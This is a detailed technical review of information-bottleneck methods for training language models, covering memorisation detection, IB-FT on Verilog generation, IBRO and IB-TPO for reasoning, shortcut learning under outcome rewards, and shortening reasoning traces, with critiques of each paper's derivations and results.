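A model can predict a text well because it has seen the text or because the text is easy to predict, and code is often easy. In *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that 38.4% of the tokens in their test functions follow from Python's syntax, such as closing brackets. Min-K% excludes many of these by using only the least likely tokens, but in a conventional program even those may be easy to predict.

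Li and colleagues also tested whether Min-K% could distinguish 1,000 functions that four models had trained on from 1,000 written after the models' release. They measured how often it ranked a random seen function as more familiar than a random unseen one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Min-K% did so only 34% to 42% of the time, so it usually ranked the unseen function as more familiar. The unseen functions were longer on average, which may have made their tokens easier to predict.

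A competition described in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove such giveaways by keeping only code files that a keyword-based classifier had sorted wrongly. On the same scale, Min-K% scored 59.7% with the model StarCoder2-3B. The winning entry, which also used the model's internal activations, scored 77.3%. Min-K% is therefore weak evidence that a model has seen a particular piece of code.

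DeepSeek-Coder cannot have memorised the exact examples in OriGen, because it came out six months before Cui and colleagues published the work in July 2024. They made the examples by having Claude 3 Haiku describe existing Verilog programs and then write new versions from the descriptions. DeepSeek-Coder may have trained on the older programs, and it probably knew how to write standard components.

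The biographies are a poor reference for code because they describe people who do not exist, whose birthplaces nobody can predict. This text should be harder for a model to predict than ordinary prose, which should itself be harder to predict than a standard circuit. A fairer comparison would use Verilog produced by the same process from programs newer than the model, much as Cooper and colleagues paired older and newer books by the same author.

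A behavioural test would also help. *Memorize or Generalize?* (2025) turns familiar coding tasks into new ones and checks whether a model gives a solution close to the old one and fails the new task. Unlike Min-K%, this test distinguishes harmful memorisation from the sensible reuse of common code.

### How IB-FT works

IB-FT puts a Gaussian bottleneck on a middle layer of the model:

1. The model reads an example x and computes its hidden representation h at a chosen layer, such as layer 20.
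2. An encoder turns h into a Gaussian distribution q(z|h) and draws z from it.
3. The compression term charges for the KL divergence of this distribution from a standard normal prior r, as in InfoRM.
4. The prediction term rewards the model for predicting the correct code y from z.
5. Training adds both terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

The loss for one example is

−ln p(y|x) + α·[D(q(z|h)‖r) − β·ln p(y|z)]

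The weight α multiplies the whole bottleneck part, while β multiplies only its prediction term. For OriGen, Wang and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.02, which gives weights of 1 for the ordinary loss, 0.1 for compression and 0.002 for prediction from z.

With these weights, it is hard to see how the bottleneck would work as intended. As in the four-prompt example, keeping nothing is best when β is below 1. At β = 0.02, the bracketed part of the loss is therefore lowest when z is pure noise, unless the software scales the terms differently from the published formula. Keeping nothing need not hurt the model's answers, because the ordinary loss, as written, does not pass through z. The encoder could therefore ignore h without incurring a penalty or changing the rest of the model.

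IB-FT did, however, change the model's hidden representations. Wang and colleagues paired highly familiar examples with unfamiliar ones and compared their representations at layer 20. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the two groups further apart than in the base model, while IB-FT cut both the distance and the angle between them by more than half. They take this as a sign that the model now treats the two groups more equally. But they compared only pairs with one example from each group, so the same drop would appear if IB-FT drew all representations closer together, with no special effect on memorised examples.

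The paper does not say whether the bottleneck stays in place when the model generates code. One of the released models, OPTML Group's *codellama_RTL_IB*, contains only a LoRA adapter (a small set of trained changes to CodeLlama's weights) and files for splitting text into tokens. It has no bottleneck encoder, so the bottleneck can affect the generated code only through what the other weights learned during training. The recitation filter, by contrast, keeps its added layer during generation and turns off only the noise.

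### More consistent answers

Wang and colleagues tested the OriGen models on VerilogEval, a benchmark of circuit-design exercises. According to *From English to ASIC* (2024), all the exercises come from HDLBits, a website for learning Verilog. One set has 156 exercises with descriptions written by people, and the other has 143 with descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues say that human annotators grade the answers to the human-written set, but *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic check that simulates the circuit and compares its output with a correct design's.

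The usual measure is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. If c of n samples are correct, it is

1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A problem that the model solves in three of ten samples scores 30% at k = 1, 92% at k = 5 and 100% at k = 10. Pass@k is therefore generous to a model that is rarely right. Wang and colleagues add a stricter measure that requires at least m of the k samples to be correct. Similar measures already existed, including one that *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes, in which all k must be correct.

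These are the results for DeepSeek-Coder-7B on the human-written problems:

| Measure | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | IB-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the first try | 34.62% | 42.63% | 51.99% |
| At least 1 of 10 correct | 44.23% | 57.77% | 55.77% |
| At least 2 of 10 correct | 42.31% | 54.49% | 54.49% |
| At least 5 of 10 correct | 36.54% | 41.03% | 51.92% |
| All 10 correct | 24.36% | 27.56% | 48.07% |

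With 156 problems, the last four rows give the approximate number of problems at each level of success:

| Correct samples out of 10 | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | IB-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 | 66 | 69 |
| 1 to 4 | 12 | 26 | 6 |
| 5 to 9 | 19 | 21 | 6 |
| 10 | 38 | 43 | 75 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 43 problems on every attempt and another 47 on only some attempts. After IB-FT, it solved 75 on every attempt and 12 on only some. IB-FT therefore made the model more reliable, but it did not increase the number of problems solved at least once. That total was 87 with IB-FT, 90 with ordinary fine-tuning and 69 for the base model, so the supposed barrier did not stop ordinary fine-tuning from teaching the model something new.

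Reliability matters to anyone who wants a single working program. However, a model can become more consistent just by concentrating its probability on its most likely answer, right or wrong. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) notes that two versions of a model with the same Pass@k can differ greatly in how often all their samples are correct. It would help to know how ordinary fine-tuning performs when the model always outputs the most likely token. Wang and colleagues sometimes describe their first-try score as measured this way, but 42.63% of 156 problems is 66.5, which is not a whole number, so the score must be an average over several samples.

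On the machine-written problems, first-try accuracy rose from 67.83% to 75.67%, and the share of problems with all ten samples correct rose from 49.65% to 69.23%. The share solved at least once rose from 76.92% to 79.02%, an increase of only three problems.

### Other models and temperatures

The effect was smaller for CodeLlama-7B. On the human-written problems, IB-FT raised first-try accuracy from 46.15% to 49.68% and the share of problems with all ten samples correct from 43.59% to 45.51%.

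Some of the CodeLlama figures contradict each other. With ordinary fine-tuning, 48.72% of problems reportedly had at least two correct samples out of ten, but only 43.98% had at least one. The IB-FT row has the same error, with 51.28% for at least two and 46.81% for at least one.

Wang and colleagues trained models on Evol-CodeAlpaca-V1 and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. For Llama-3-8B, first-try accuracy was 56.70% with ordinary fine-tuning and 61.60% with IB-FT. The share of problems solved in all ten attempts rose from 30.49% to 37.20%, while the share solved at least once barely changed, from 79.27% to 79.88%. For the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B, first-try accuracy rose from 51.28% to 54.57%. That comparison is doubtful because the scores for ordinary fine-tuning match whole numbers of problems out of 156, the size of the Verilog test, rather than 164.

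The differences between IB-FT and ordinary fine-tuning were largest when Wang and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random. The model divides its token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a token with a 90% chance against a single alternative at temperature 1 has a 99.998% chance at 0.2, the default in these tests. At temperature 1, all five samples were correct on 34.22% of the human-written problems with IB-FT and 4.32% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the machine-written problems, the figures were 50.34% and 2.10%.

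The IB-FT model evidently gives its preferred programs much more probability. But at temperature 0.6, the model with ordinary fine-tuning scored below the base model by 12.92% to 18.96% on the human-written problems, so something may have gone wrong in that baseline, possibly overtraining. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that long fine-tuning and high learning rates can leave a model with good test accuracy but high perplexity on test data. Such a model could do well at a low temperature and badly at a high one. Wang and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data) and report no shorter run.

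### A weak baseline and missing controls

There is further evidence that the baseline was weak. Cui and colleagues had already fine-tuned the same DeepSeek model on OriGen with ordinary LoRA, and tested it on the same human-written problems:

| Training | First try | At least 1 of 5 correct | At least 1 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in the IB-FT study | 42.63% | 54.60% | 57.77% |
| IB-FT | 51.99% | 54.86% | 55.77% |
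| Ordinary, in the OriGen study | 54.4% | 60.1% | 64.2% |

The base model's first-try scores were close in the two studies (34.6% and 31.7%), so an easier test is unlikely to explain the gap. Batch sizes differed, and other settings may have too. The older result doesn't show how consistent that model was over ten samples, but it shows that ordinary fine-tuning on this dataset can beat IB-FT at all three measures, so better training settings might overcome the barrier without a bottleneck.

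Showing that compression matters would require comparing IB-FT with other ways of restraining fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Low-Resource Fine-Tuning with Multi-View Compressed Representations* (2022) lists several, including dropout (randomly ignoring parts of a layer's output), added Gaussian noise and weight decay, which here penalises moving the weights far from their starting values. *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2021) tested an earlier bottleneck on the small model BERT against weight decay and mixout, which randomly resets some weights to their original values.

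Another option is to penalise changes in the model's output. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the KL divergence from a reference model and interprets this penalty, too, as an information bottleneck. That interpretation requires a prior that does not depend on the input. The reference model is usually given the same prompt, so the penalty is zero if the fine-tuned model is identical to it, however much information about the prompt the output contains. The penalty is still a useful alternative to IB-FT because it could keep a model stable without compressing anything.

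The appendices to the IB-FT paper contain none of these controls. Wang and colleagues used the same dropout rate of 5% in the LoRA adapter for both kinds of training and did not vary it. They searched for good values of α and β for IB-FT but describe only one configuration of ordinary fine-tuning for each dataset. They report no repeat runs with different random seeds, which matters most for the smaller gains, such as CodeLlama's increase from 68 to 71 problems solved every time. They also report no run with only the KL penalty switched off, the closest equivalent to the ordinary layer that El Zein and colleagues used as a control.

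## Using the bottleneck to train better reasoning

IB-FT teaches a model to copy answers that already exist. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (Lei, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the bottleneck to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to choose which of a model's own reasoning traces to reinforce. Its method, IBRO, adds one term to the training objective, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored about two points higher on competition mathematics. However, the term does not follow from the bottleneck. When another team re-ran the method on three models, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of about 2.

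### From the objective to one line of code

In IBRO, the input is the question q, the representation is the trace r and the target is the correct answer a. Training should minimise

I(q;r) − β·I(r;a)

where β multiplies the prediction term. A good trace would contain much information about the answer but depend little on the question's incidental details, so that the same way of reasoning works on new questions.

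Neither term can be computed for whole traces, so Lei and colleagues derive a substitute:

1. Write both terms as entropies: I(q;r) = H(r) − H(r|q) and I(r;a) = H(r) − H(r|a).
2. Assume that the distribution of traces, averaged over all questions, stays the same during training. H(r) is then a constant, which leaves β·H(r|a) − H(r|q).
3. Replace H(r|a) with an upper bound, H(r|q,a) plus a constant.
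4. Split both entropies into sums over tokens. Write Hₜ for the model's entropy at token t, given the question and the earlier tokens, and Gₜ for the same entropy once the correct answer is also known. The loss for one token is β·Gₜ − Hₜ.
5. Set β to 2. Since Gₜ lies between zero and Hₜ, the loss lies between −Hₜ and Hₜ. It therefore equals λₜ·Hₜ for some λₜ between −1 and 1.
6. Replace λₜ with −Aₜ, where Aₜ is the token's advantage, an estimate of how much that token helped to earn the reward.

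Training then maximises

usual objective + α·Σ Aₜ·Hₜ

where α sets the strength of the new term. A token with an entropy of 0.5 nats and an advantage of 1.5 adds 0.75α, and one with the same entropy and an advantage of −1.5 subtracts 0.75α. Standard training code already computes both quantities, so the change to the loss is a single multiplication.

### Where the derivation fails

The derivation requires Gₜ to differ from Hₜ, but the two are equal because the model writes its trace from the question alone. Lei and colleagues themselves assume in the appendix that the trace and the reference answer are independent given the question. This must be true for a mathematics question with one correct answer, because the question already determines the answer, so knowing the answer as well adds no information.

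When Gₜ equals Hₜ, the loss for each token simplifies to (β − 1)·Hₜ. At β = 2 this is the entropy, so the objective penalises uncertainty equally at every token. λₜ is always 1, so it has no variation between tokens for the advantage to approximate. The final rule instead rewards entropy wherever the advantage is positive.

Gₜ could instead mean the model's entropy when the answer appears in its prompt. Lei and colleagues would estimate this with extra samples if sampling were not so slow. But adding the answer to the prompt changes the distribution the model samples from. Its entropy at some tokens could then be higher than Hₜ, and the limits in step 5 would no longer hold.

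A penalty on entropy can also be useful, at least in other kinds of training. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) applied one while training a model on verified solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by up to 9.04 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but fell by up to 5.60 points when it gave only the answer.

Step 2 is implausible because reinforcement learning changes how a model writes, and in these experiments the responses grew longer during training. Without the assumption in step 2, higher conditional entropy need not mean less dependence on the question. If a model added the result of a coin toss to every trace, H(r|q) would rise by 1 bit, but so would H(r), and the trace would contain the same amount of information about the question.

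Step 3 is valid, but the bound is exact only if the trace and answer together reveal the whole question. It is loosest for traces that contain little about the question, which are the ones IBRO is supposed to favour.

Taken literally, the original objective does not require any reasoning. When β is above 1, the best possible trace is the correct answer alone, just as the best summary of the four prompts was the topic. Mutual information measures only what a trace contains, so the objective does not account for whether the model needed intermediate steps to find the answer.

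Lei and colleagues also mention a more general rule, which adds a constant η to every advantage. A large positive η turns the term into an ordinary entropy bonus and a large negative η turns it into a penalty, so the framework does not determine whether entropy should go up or down.

### The generalisation bound

Lei and colleagues also present a theorem meant to show that a low IBRO loss helps a model on new questions. It limits the gap between accuracy on the training questions and accuracy on new ones to roughly

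√[(IBRO loss + ‖Δθ‖² + ln(1/δ)) / m] + √[(‖Δθ‖² + 1) / m]

Here m is the number of training questions, ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change in the model's weights, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The proof adapts an earlier theorem that links generalisation to compression, a link that researchers dispute.

The proof has to limit how much the trained weights reveal about the training data. It does so with the KL divergence from a point mass, which puts all its probability on one exact set of weights, to a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For a model with d weights, the paper gives this divergence as

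‖Δθ‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·ln(2πσ²)

The true value is infinite, because a Gaussian gives any single point a probability of zero. The formula also gives about −1.4 nats per weight when σ is 0.1 and the weights have not changed, although a KL divergence cannot be negative.

Adding Gaussian noise with the same σ to the trained weights would make the divergence finite, at ‖Δθ‖²/(2σ²), but the theorem would then apply to the noisy model. Even a repaired bound would not support the final rule, because the proof assumes independence. Under that assumption, the IBRO loss reduces to (β − 1) times ordinary entropy, so the bound would favour penalising entropy everywhere.

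### What the extra term does

The rule might still work for reasons that have nothing to do with its derivation. Its effect depends on how the training algorithm computes the advantage, and Lei and colleagues tested two algorithms. In PPO, a second network called a critic estimates a separate advantage for each token. DAPO has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question, 16 in these experiments, and calculates

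advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

DAPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the term cannot pick out the important tokens. It rewards entropy throughout correct answers and penalises it throughout wrong ones, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero, so the bonuses and penalties cancel if correct and wrong answers are equally long and equally uncertain.

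Lei and colleagues describe this as damping. Ordinary training tends to make the model more certain of its correct answers and to spread out its probabilities after wrong ones, and the extra term resists both changes. In the experiments, entropy stayed close to its level in ordinary training but fluctuated less.

A plain entropy bonus raises entropy whether or not the answer is correct. *SAGE* (2026) shows mathematically that, in the ideal model, the bonus smooths all the probabilities, much as raising the temperature does, without steering the model towards any particular answers. In the IBRO experiments, the plain bonus often pushed entropy very high late in training, sometimes above its starting level.

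The plain bonus also made responses shorter, especially under PPO. Lei and colleagues suggest that flatter probabilities make the token that ends the response more likely. IBRO's responses were shorter than those from ordinary training when both used PPO, but longer when both used DAPO, so the compression term did not reliably shorten the text. *Reasoning as Compression* uses a different, conditional form of the bottleneck to try to shorten traces.

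### Two points on a hundred problems

Lei and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 17,000 mathematics questions with whole-number answers. They tested it on three American competitions: AMC23, with 40 problems, and AIME24 and AIME25, with 30 each. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

| Training | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average | Average of ten best checkpoints |
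|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.8 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 31.5 | 30.5 |
| PPO, plain entropy bonus | 63.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 | 29.5 | 28.7 |
| PPO, IBRO | 67.3 | 20.3 | 13.6 | 33.7 | 33.2 |
| DAPO | 86.3 | 18.6 | 17.0 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| DAPO, plain entropy bonus | 82.5 | 20.3 | 11.6 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
| DAPO, IBRO | 85.1 | 25.4 | 17.7 | 42.7 | 41.7 |

With either algorithm, IBRO solves about two more problems in a hundred than ordinary training. With DAPO, the entire gain comes from AIME24, where the score rose by 6.8 points, or two problems out of 30. On the other two tests combined, IBRO did very slightly worse than DAPO alone.

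Averaging over 32 attempts removes much of the randomness that comes from sampling, but not the randomness from the training run or the choice of problems. Lei and colleagues report no repeat runs. The first four columns of scores come from the best checkpoints (saved versions of the model), chosen by their results on the same tests. This favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. Averaging the ten best checkpoints reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. With that averaging, the gain is 2.7 points under PPO and 1.6 under DAPO.

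The comparison with the plain bonus is also uneven, because the plain bonus had a strength α of 0.001, while IBRO's was 0.005. Lei and colleagues reasonably chose the larger value for IBRO because positive and negative advantages partly cancel, but they tested the plain bonus at only one strength. A more informative control would give the bonus only to correct answers, or shuffle the advantages between answers before multiplying.

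The results suggest that picking out important tokens contributes little. IBRO gained 2.2 points under PPO, where advantages vary from token to token, and 2.1 under DAPO, where they do not.

### A second team's results

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live The Balance*, tested IBRO as a rival to a method of their own. They found no official code, so they wrote the extra term themselves and used the recommended strength of 0.005. Their baseline was GRPO, the group-based algorithm from which DAPO derives. The table gives average scores for three Qwen3 base models, over seven tests for the two smaller models and five for the largest:

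| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 32.0 | 40.5 |
| GRPO | 26.3 | 40.7 | 46.9 |
| GRPO, plain entropy bonus | 24.9 | 41.4 | 48.2 |
| GRPO, IBRO | 25.9 | 41.6 | 48.9 |
| IB-TPO (their own method) | 29.2 | 44.3 | 50.9 |

IBRO beat the plain bonus on all three models, but only by 1.0, 0.2 and 0.7 points, compared with more than 4 in the original study. It did slightly worse than GRPO alone on the smallest model and better on the other two. Nearly half of the gain on the 8-billion-parameter model came from an instruction-following test, not from mathematics.

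Jiang and colleagues did not replicate the original experiment exactly. They capped responses at about 2,000 tokens, a tenth of the original limit, and trained for one pass through the data, or about 130 steps, compared with 7,200 in the original DAPO runs. A regulariser that prevents entropy from collapsing might matter more in longer training.

### Replacing the reference answer with success

IB-TPO avoids the problem of the two equal entropies. In place of the reference answer, Jiang and colleagues condition on the event that the model reaches the correct answer. Whether an attempt succeeds does depend on its trace, even when the question is fixed. They also work with whole reasoning steps, separated by blank lines, and score the choice of each step as

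(β + 1)·H(step) − β·H(step | success)

The score is high when the model considers many different next steps but only a few of them lead to the correct answer. To estimate the chance of success, the method samples several continuations and counts how many are correct. During training, each step gets an extra reward proportional to

success rate after the step / success rate before it − (1 + 1/β)

With β at 5, a step must multiply the success rate by more than 1.2 to earn a positive reward. A step that raises the rate from 40% to 60% scores 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, and one that leaves it unchanged scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. This score is then multiplied by the step's probability under a reference model.

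The link to the bottleneck is still approximate. Like Lei and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues drop H(r). They also estimate the second entropy from whatever steps the model samples, but the definition requires an average over steps that lead to success.

IB-TPO also uses the score to choose where to branch. It writes four complete answers, then adds eight more by restarting from the highest-scoring steps, using about as many tokens as eight separate answers. Much of the improvement seems to come from this sampling. On three tests with the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 30.4%, branching alone raised this to 33.2%, and adding the extra reward raised it to 34.3%. When branches were chosen by plain entropy instead, with the extra reward kept, the average was 32.7%. The bottleneck score therefore seems to guide branching better than entropy, though Jiang and colleagues report no repeat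 runs either.

### Other evidence on advantage-weighted entropy

Deng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *I²B-LPO*, use IBRO's term in a more complicated system. At uncertain points in a trace, a separate network steers the model towards several different continuations. The system then uses the average of Aₜ·Hₜ both to decide which traces to discard and as an extra training objective. The paper repeats much of Lei and colleagues' derivation, including the step from λₜ to the advantage.

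Adding the term to the training objective alone raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 66.7% to 78.3% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The gain was 2.3 points on a set of olympiad problems and at most 0.6 points on the two AIME tests. These comparisons keep the rest of the system fixed, but they do not include a plain entropy bonus in the same place.

The large gain may partly reflect weak training settings. In this study, GRPO alone brought Qwen2.5-7B to 54.4% on MATH-500. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.3% with the same algorithm, model and test.

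Gu and colleagues also suggest, without relying on the bottleneck, why advantage-weighted entropy might help. They started from a simple algorithm that gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. One variant gave more weight to correct answers on hard questions. Entropy stayed higher than with the original algorithm, and Qwen3-4B's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 53.7% to 55.3%. Another variant gave more weight to wrong answers on easy questions and less to wrong answers on hard ones. Entropy fell, but the score still rose from 53.7% to 54.5%.

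They conclude that uncertainty is useful when it keeps several correct solutions available, and harmful when it comes from failed attempts. IBRO under DAPO pushes uncertainty in both of the directions they recommend. A plain entropy bonus raised entropy but did not help the model solve more of the questions it had failed on every attempt, though it did raise GRPO's average from 56.5% to 57.5%. The best version of their own method reached 59.4%.

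Other recent methods also treat correct and wrong answers differently. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) controls entropy by changing the weight of tokens with positive advantages in the loss. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) measures entropy only over answers that the checker has accepted. These methods give some independent support to the idea behind IBRO's final rule and make it plausible, but this support does not come from the bottleneck.

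### When only the final answer earns a reward

IBRO uses compression to make reasoning generalise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that compression can have the opposite effect when training rewards only the final answer. If a shortcut earns the reward, a model under pressure to compress will keep the shortcut and drop the reasoning.

Their theory divides a question into the logic C needed to solve it, a shortcut S and irrelevant noise. The shortcut might be a phrase that happens to predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. They describe training with the objective

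−I(Z;R) + β·I(X;Z)

where X is the question, Z is the model's representation, R is the reward (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), and β multiplies the compression term. They present this as a way to think about training, not as the loss that developers use. The argument rests on two assumptions:

- In the training data, the logic adds nothing to the prediction of the reward once the shortcut is known.
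- The shortcut takes far fewer examples to learn than the logic.

From the first assumption, Chen and colleagues show that a representation based only on the shortcut can predict the reward as well as any other. Their claim that training will lead to this representation comes from the second assumption, not from the bottleneck. The compression term penalises the information a representation stores, not the computation needed to produce it. So if the shortcut and the logic both predict the answer perfectly, a representation that keeps only the answer takes the same number of bits whichever one produced it.

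The reward R is also an awkward target because a model that is always right always receives a reward of 1. No representation can carry information about a constant, so I(Z;R) is zero, the same as for a model that is always wrong. The correct answer would be a better choice of Y.

Chen and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the error on unfamiliar problems:

error ≥ (1 − η)·δ

Here η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut still works, and δ is the lowest possible average error on the rest. If the shortcut works on 80% of problem types and the average error on the others is at least 0.5, the overall error is at least 0.1. The bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so more examples of the same kind would not help. The bound holds for a model that relies entirely on the shortcut, but it does not show that training produces such a model. Chen and colleagues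 do not estimate η or δ for any real dataset.

The proposed remedy for shortcuts is a process reward model, which grades each reasoning step as well as the final answer. The proof that this removes shortcuts assumes that a shortcut cannot produce valid steps.

To test the theory, they took 472 problems from MATH and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a version of each with altered rules. If addition comes before multiplication, for instance, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The shortcut in this test is the habit of using the ordinary rules. The scores are averages over five runs:

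| Model | Reward | Ordinary rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Models trained with step-by-step rewards did much better under the altered rules than models trained on final answers, although the two groups were nearly equal under the ordinary rules. Some models trained on final answers restated the new rule correctly but still calculated in the usual order. This is good evidence that step-by-step rewards can make a model follow unfamiliar rules more reliably.

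It is weaker evidence that rewarding final answers causes shortcuts. Models learn the ordinary order of operations in pre-training, and Chen and colleagues report no scores from before reinforcement learning, so the gap may already have existed. They also do not describe the training data, so the step-by-step rewards may already have taught the models to follow altered rules.

A second experiment tested whether the models' hidden representations encoded the true operation in problems where a symbol such as "+" stood for a different one. Simple classifiers predicted the operation from these representations. For models trained with final-answer rewards, they did little better than chance at any layer, while for models trained with step-by-step rewards, their accuracy rose in layers 16 to 24. Chen and colleagues ran this test once per model. The models may also use information that a simple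 classifier can't find, since Qwen2.5-7B trained with final-answer rewards still solved 44% of the problems with altered rules.

IBRO would not remove such shortcuts. Under DAPO, its advantages depend on the outcome of the whole response, so a trace that reaches the correct answer by a shortcut gets the same entropy bonus per token as one with correct reasoning.

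## Shortening reasoning traces and retrieved text

Long reasoning traces take a lot of time and compute to generate, so developers train models to reach the same answers with less text, usually by penalising length. In *Reasoning as Compression*, Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi instead use the information bottleneck to penalise each token by how hard it is to predict. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 1.5 points higher on mathematics, with traces about 24% shorter. The method beat a plain length penalty in a direct comparison, but a more refined length-based method did about as well.

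### Only what the question leaves out

A transformer can read the question again when it writes its answer, so the trace need carry only what the question does not already give. Massoli and colleagues therefore maximise

I(Z;Y|X) − β·I(X;Z)

where X is the question, Z the trace and Y the answer, and β multiplies the compression term. The first term is the information that the trace adds about the answer for a reader who already has the question.

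This only makes sense if Y is the answer that the model produces. A question with one correct answer already determines the reference answer, so no trace can add information about it. IBRO's derivation failed for the same reason. A trace can add information about the model's own answer, because a model often cannot answer a hard question immediately, and what it writes first changes its answer.

The information a trace carries about the model's answer does not measure whether that answer is correct. Suppose half of the traces for a question lead to the answer 16 and half to 17. The trace then carries 1 bit about the model's answer, although half of the answers are wrong. If every trace led to the correct answer, the trace would carry no information about the answer, because the answer would never vary.

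To get from information to correctness, the derivation assumes that each question has one answer and that the model's answers match the true ones. Under those assumptions, the information term is zero. The derivation replaces this term with a lower bound, the average log-probability of the correct answer, which is at most zero and reaches zero when the model is always right. Rewarding correct answers is a sensible goal, but it does not follow from the mutual information.

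### The price of a token

The compression half of the derivation is sounder. It follows the 2016 procedure and replaces the unknown overall distribution of traces with a prior Q:

I(X;Z) ≤ E[−ln Q(Z)] − H(Z|X)

The prior is a frozen Qwen2.5 base model, which has had no instruction training and is given the trace without the question. The first term is the trace's total surprisal, the sum of −ln Q over its tokens. A token adds 0.11 nats if the base model gives it a probability of 90%, and 4.6 nats if the probability is 1%.

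Massoli and colleagues leave the second term, the entropy of the traces for a given question, out of the reward. They suggest that the entropy bonus in some reinforcement learning algorithms takes care of it, though their list of training settings includes no such bonus. The bound survives the omission, because the entropy of text cannot be negative, but it becomes looser. The reward for a trace is then

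reward = correct + β·Σ ln Q(zₜ | z₁…zₜ₋₁)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each logarithm is negative or zero, so the sum is a price. Because the base model does not see the question, copying an unusual detail from the question is expensive the first time and usually cheaper after that.

### Length penalties as a special case

A uniform prior gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the probability 1/V, so each token adds ln V to the penalty, and a trace of T tokens has a total penalty of T·ln V. An ordinary length penalty is therefore the same formula with a uniform prior, which contains no information about language.

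The penalty on a reasoning trace can be much larger under the uniform prior than under the base model. With a vocabulary of 152,000, each token adds 11.9 nats under the uniform prior. At a weight β of 0.00015, a trace of 3,000 tokens then incurs a penalty of 5.4, more than five times the reward for a correct answer. If the same trace is fairly predictable under the base model, at an average of 0.5 nats per token, the penalty is 0.23.

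Massoli and colleagues also interpret penalties for missing a target length as a prior centred on that length. This works for a distribution over lengths but not for one over texts. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by 152,000, but the proposed prior lowers each text's probability by a factor of only about 2.7, so almost all of the probability would fall on the longest texts allowed.

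Almost any penalty can be rewritten as a prior in this way, so only experiments, not the framework, can show whether penalising surprisal works better than penalising length.

### Long but predictable text is cheap

A passage of 1,000 tokens at 0.1 nats each receives the same penalty as one of 100 tokens at 1 nat each, although the user waits about ten times as long for it. The penalty could therefore encourage a model to write long passages of stock phrases and to avoid rare words and symbols, even useful ones.

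The trained models did not do this. The original traces had long stretches at about 0.1 nats per token, while the new ones mostly stayed above 0.2, so training removed much of the predictable text. One likely reason is that removing this text slightly reduced the penalty without lowering accuracy. The penalty may also directly discourage words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin detours and are probably hard to predict. The nats-per-token figures are only indirect evidence about the penalty, because the model used to measure them had access to the question and the prior did not.

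The training algorithm, GRPO, also weakens the link between β and the amount of compression. Like DAPO, standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. If all 16 answers to a question are correct, their rewards differ only in the penalty that β scales, so the division cancels β. Training then reinforces the answer with the smallest penalty equally strongly whether β is large or tiny. If all 16 are wrong, training reinforces the wrong answer with the smallest penalty.

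### Results on mathematics

Massoli and colleagues trained four models for 150 steps at two weights, 0.00005 and a stronger 0.00015. For the three small models, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter prior at both weights. They also tried a 7-billion-parameter prior on these models, but didn't tune the weight for it. For DLER-7B, they used only the larger prior. The table gives average accuracy and average tokens per trace on five mathematics tests. L1-Exact is a penalty for missing a target length.

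| Model | Original | Milder | Stronger | Larger prior | L1-Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 44.8% / 6,747 | 46.3% / 5,101 | 45.7% / 4,814 | 44.7% / 3,370 | 39.7% / 2,334 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 43.8% / 16,961 | 46.1% / 15,737 | 44.5% / 14,458 | 44.7% / 13,602 | 42.4% / 16,474 |
| DLER-1.5B | 43.7% / 2,799 | 45.0% / 2,621 | 44.2% / 2,484 | 42.2% / 1,705 | 43.9% / 2,583 |
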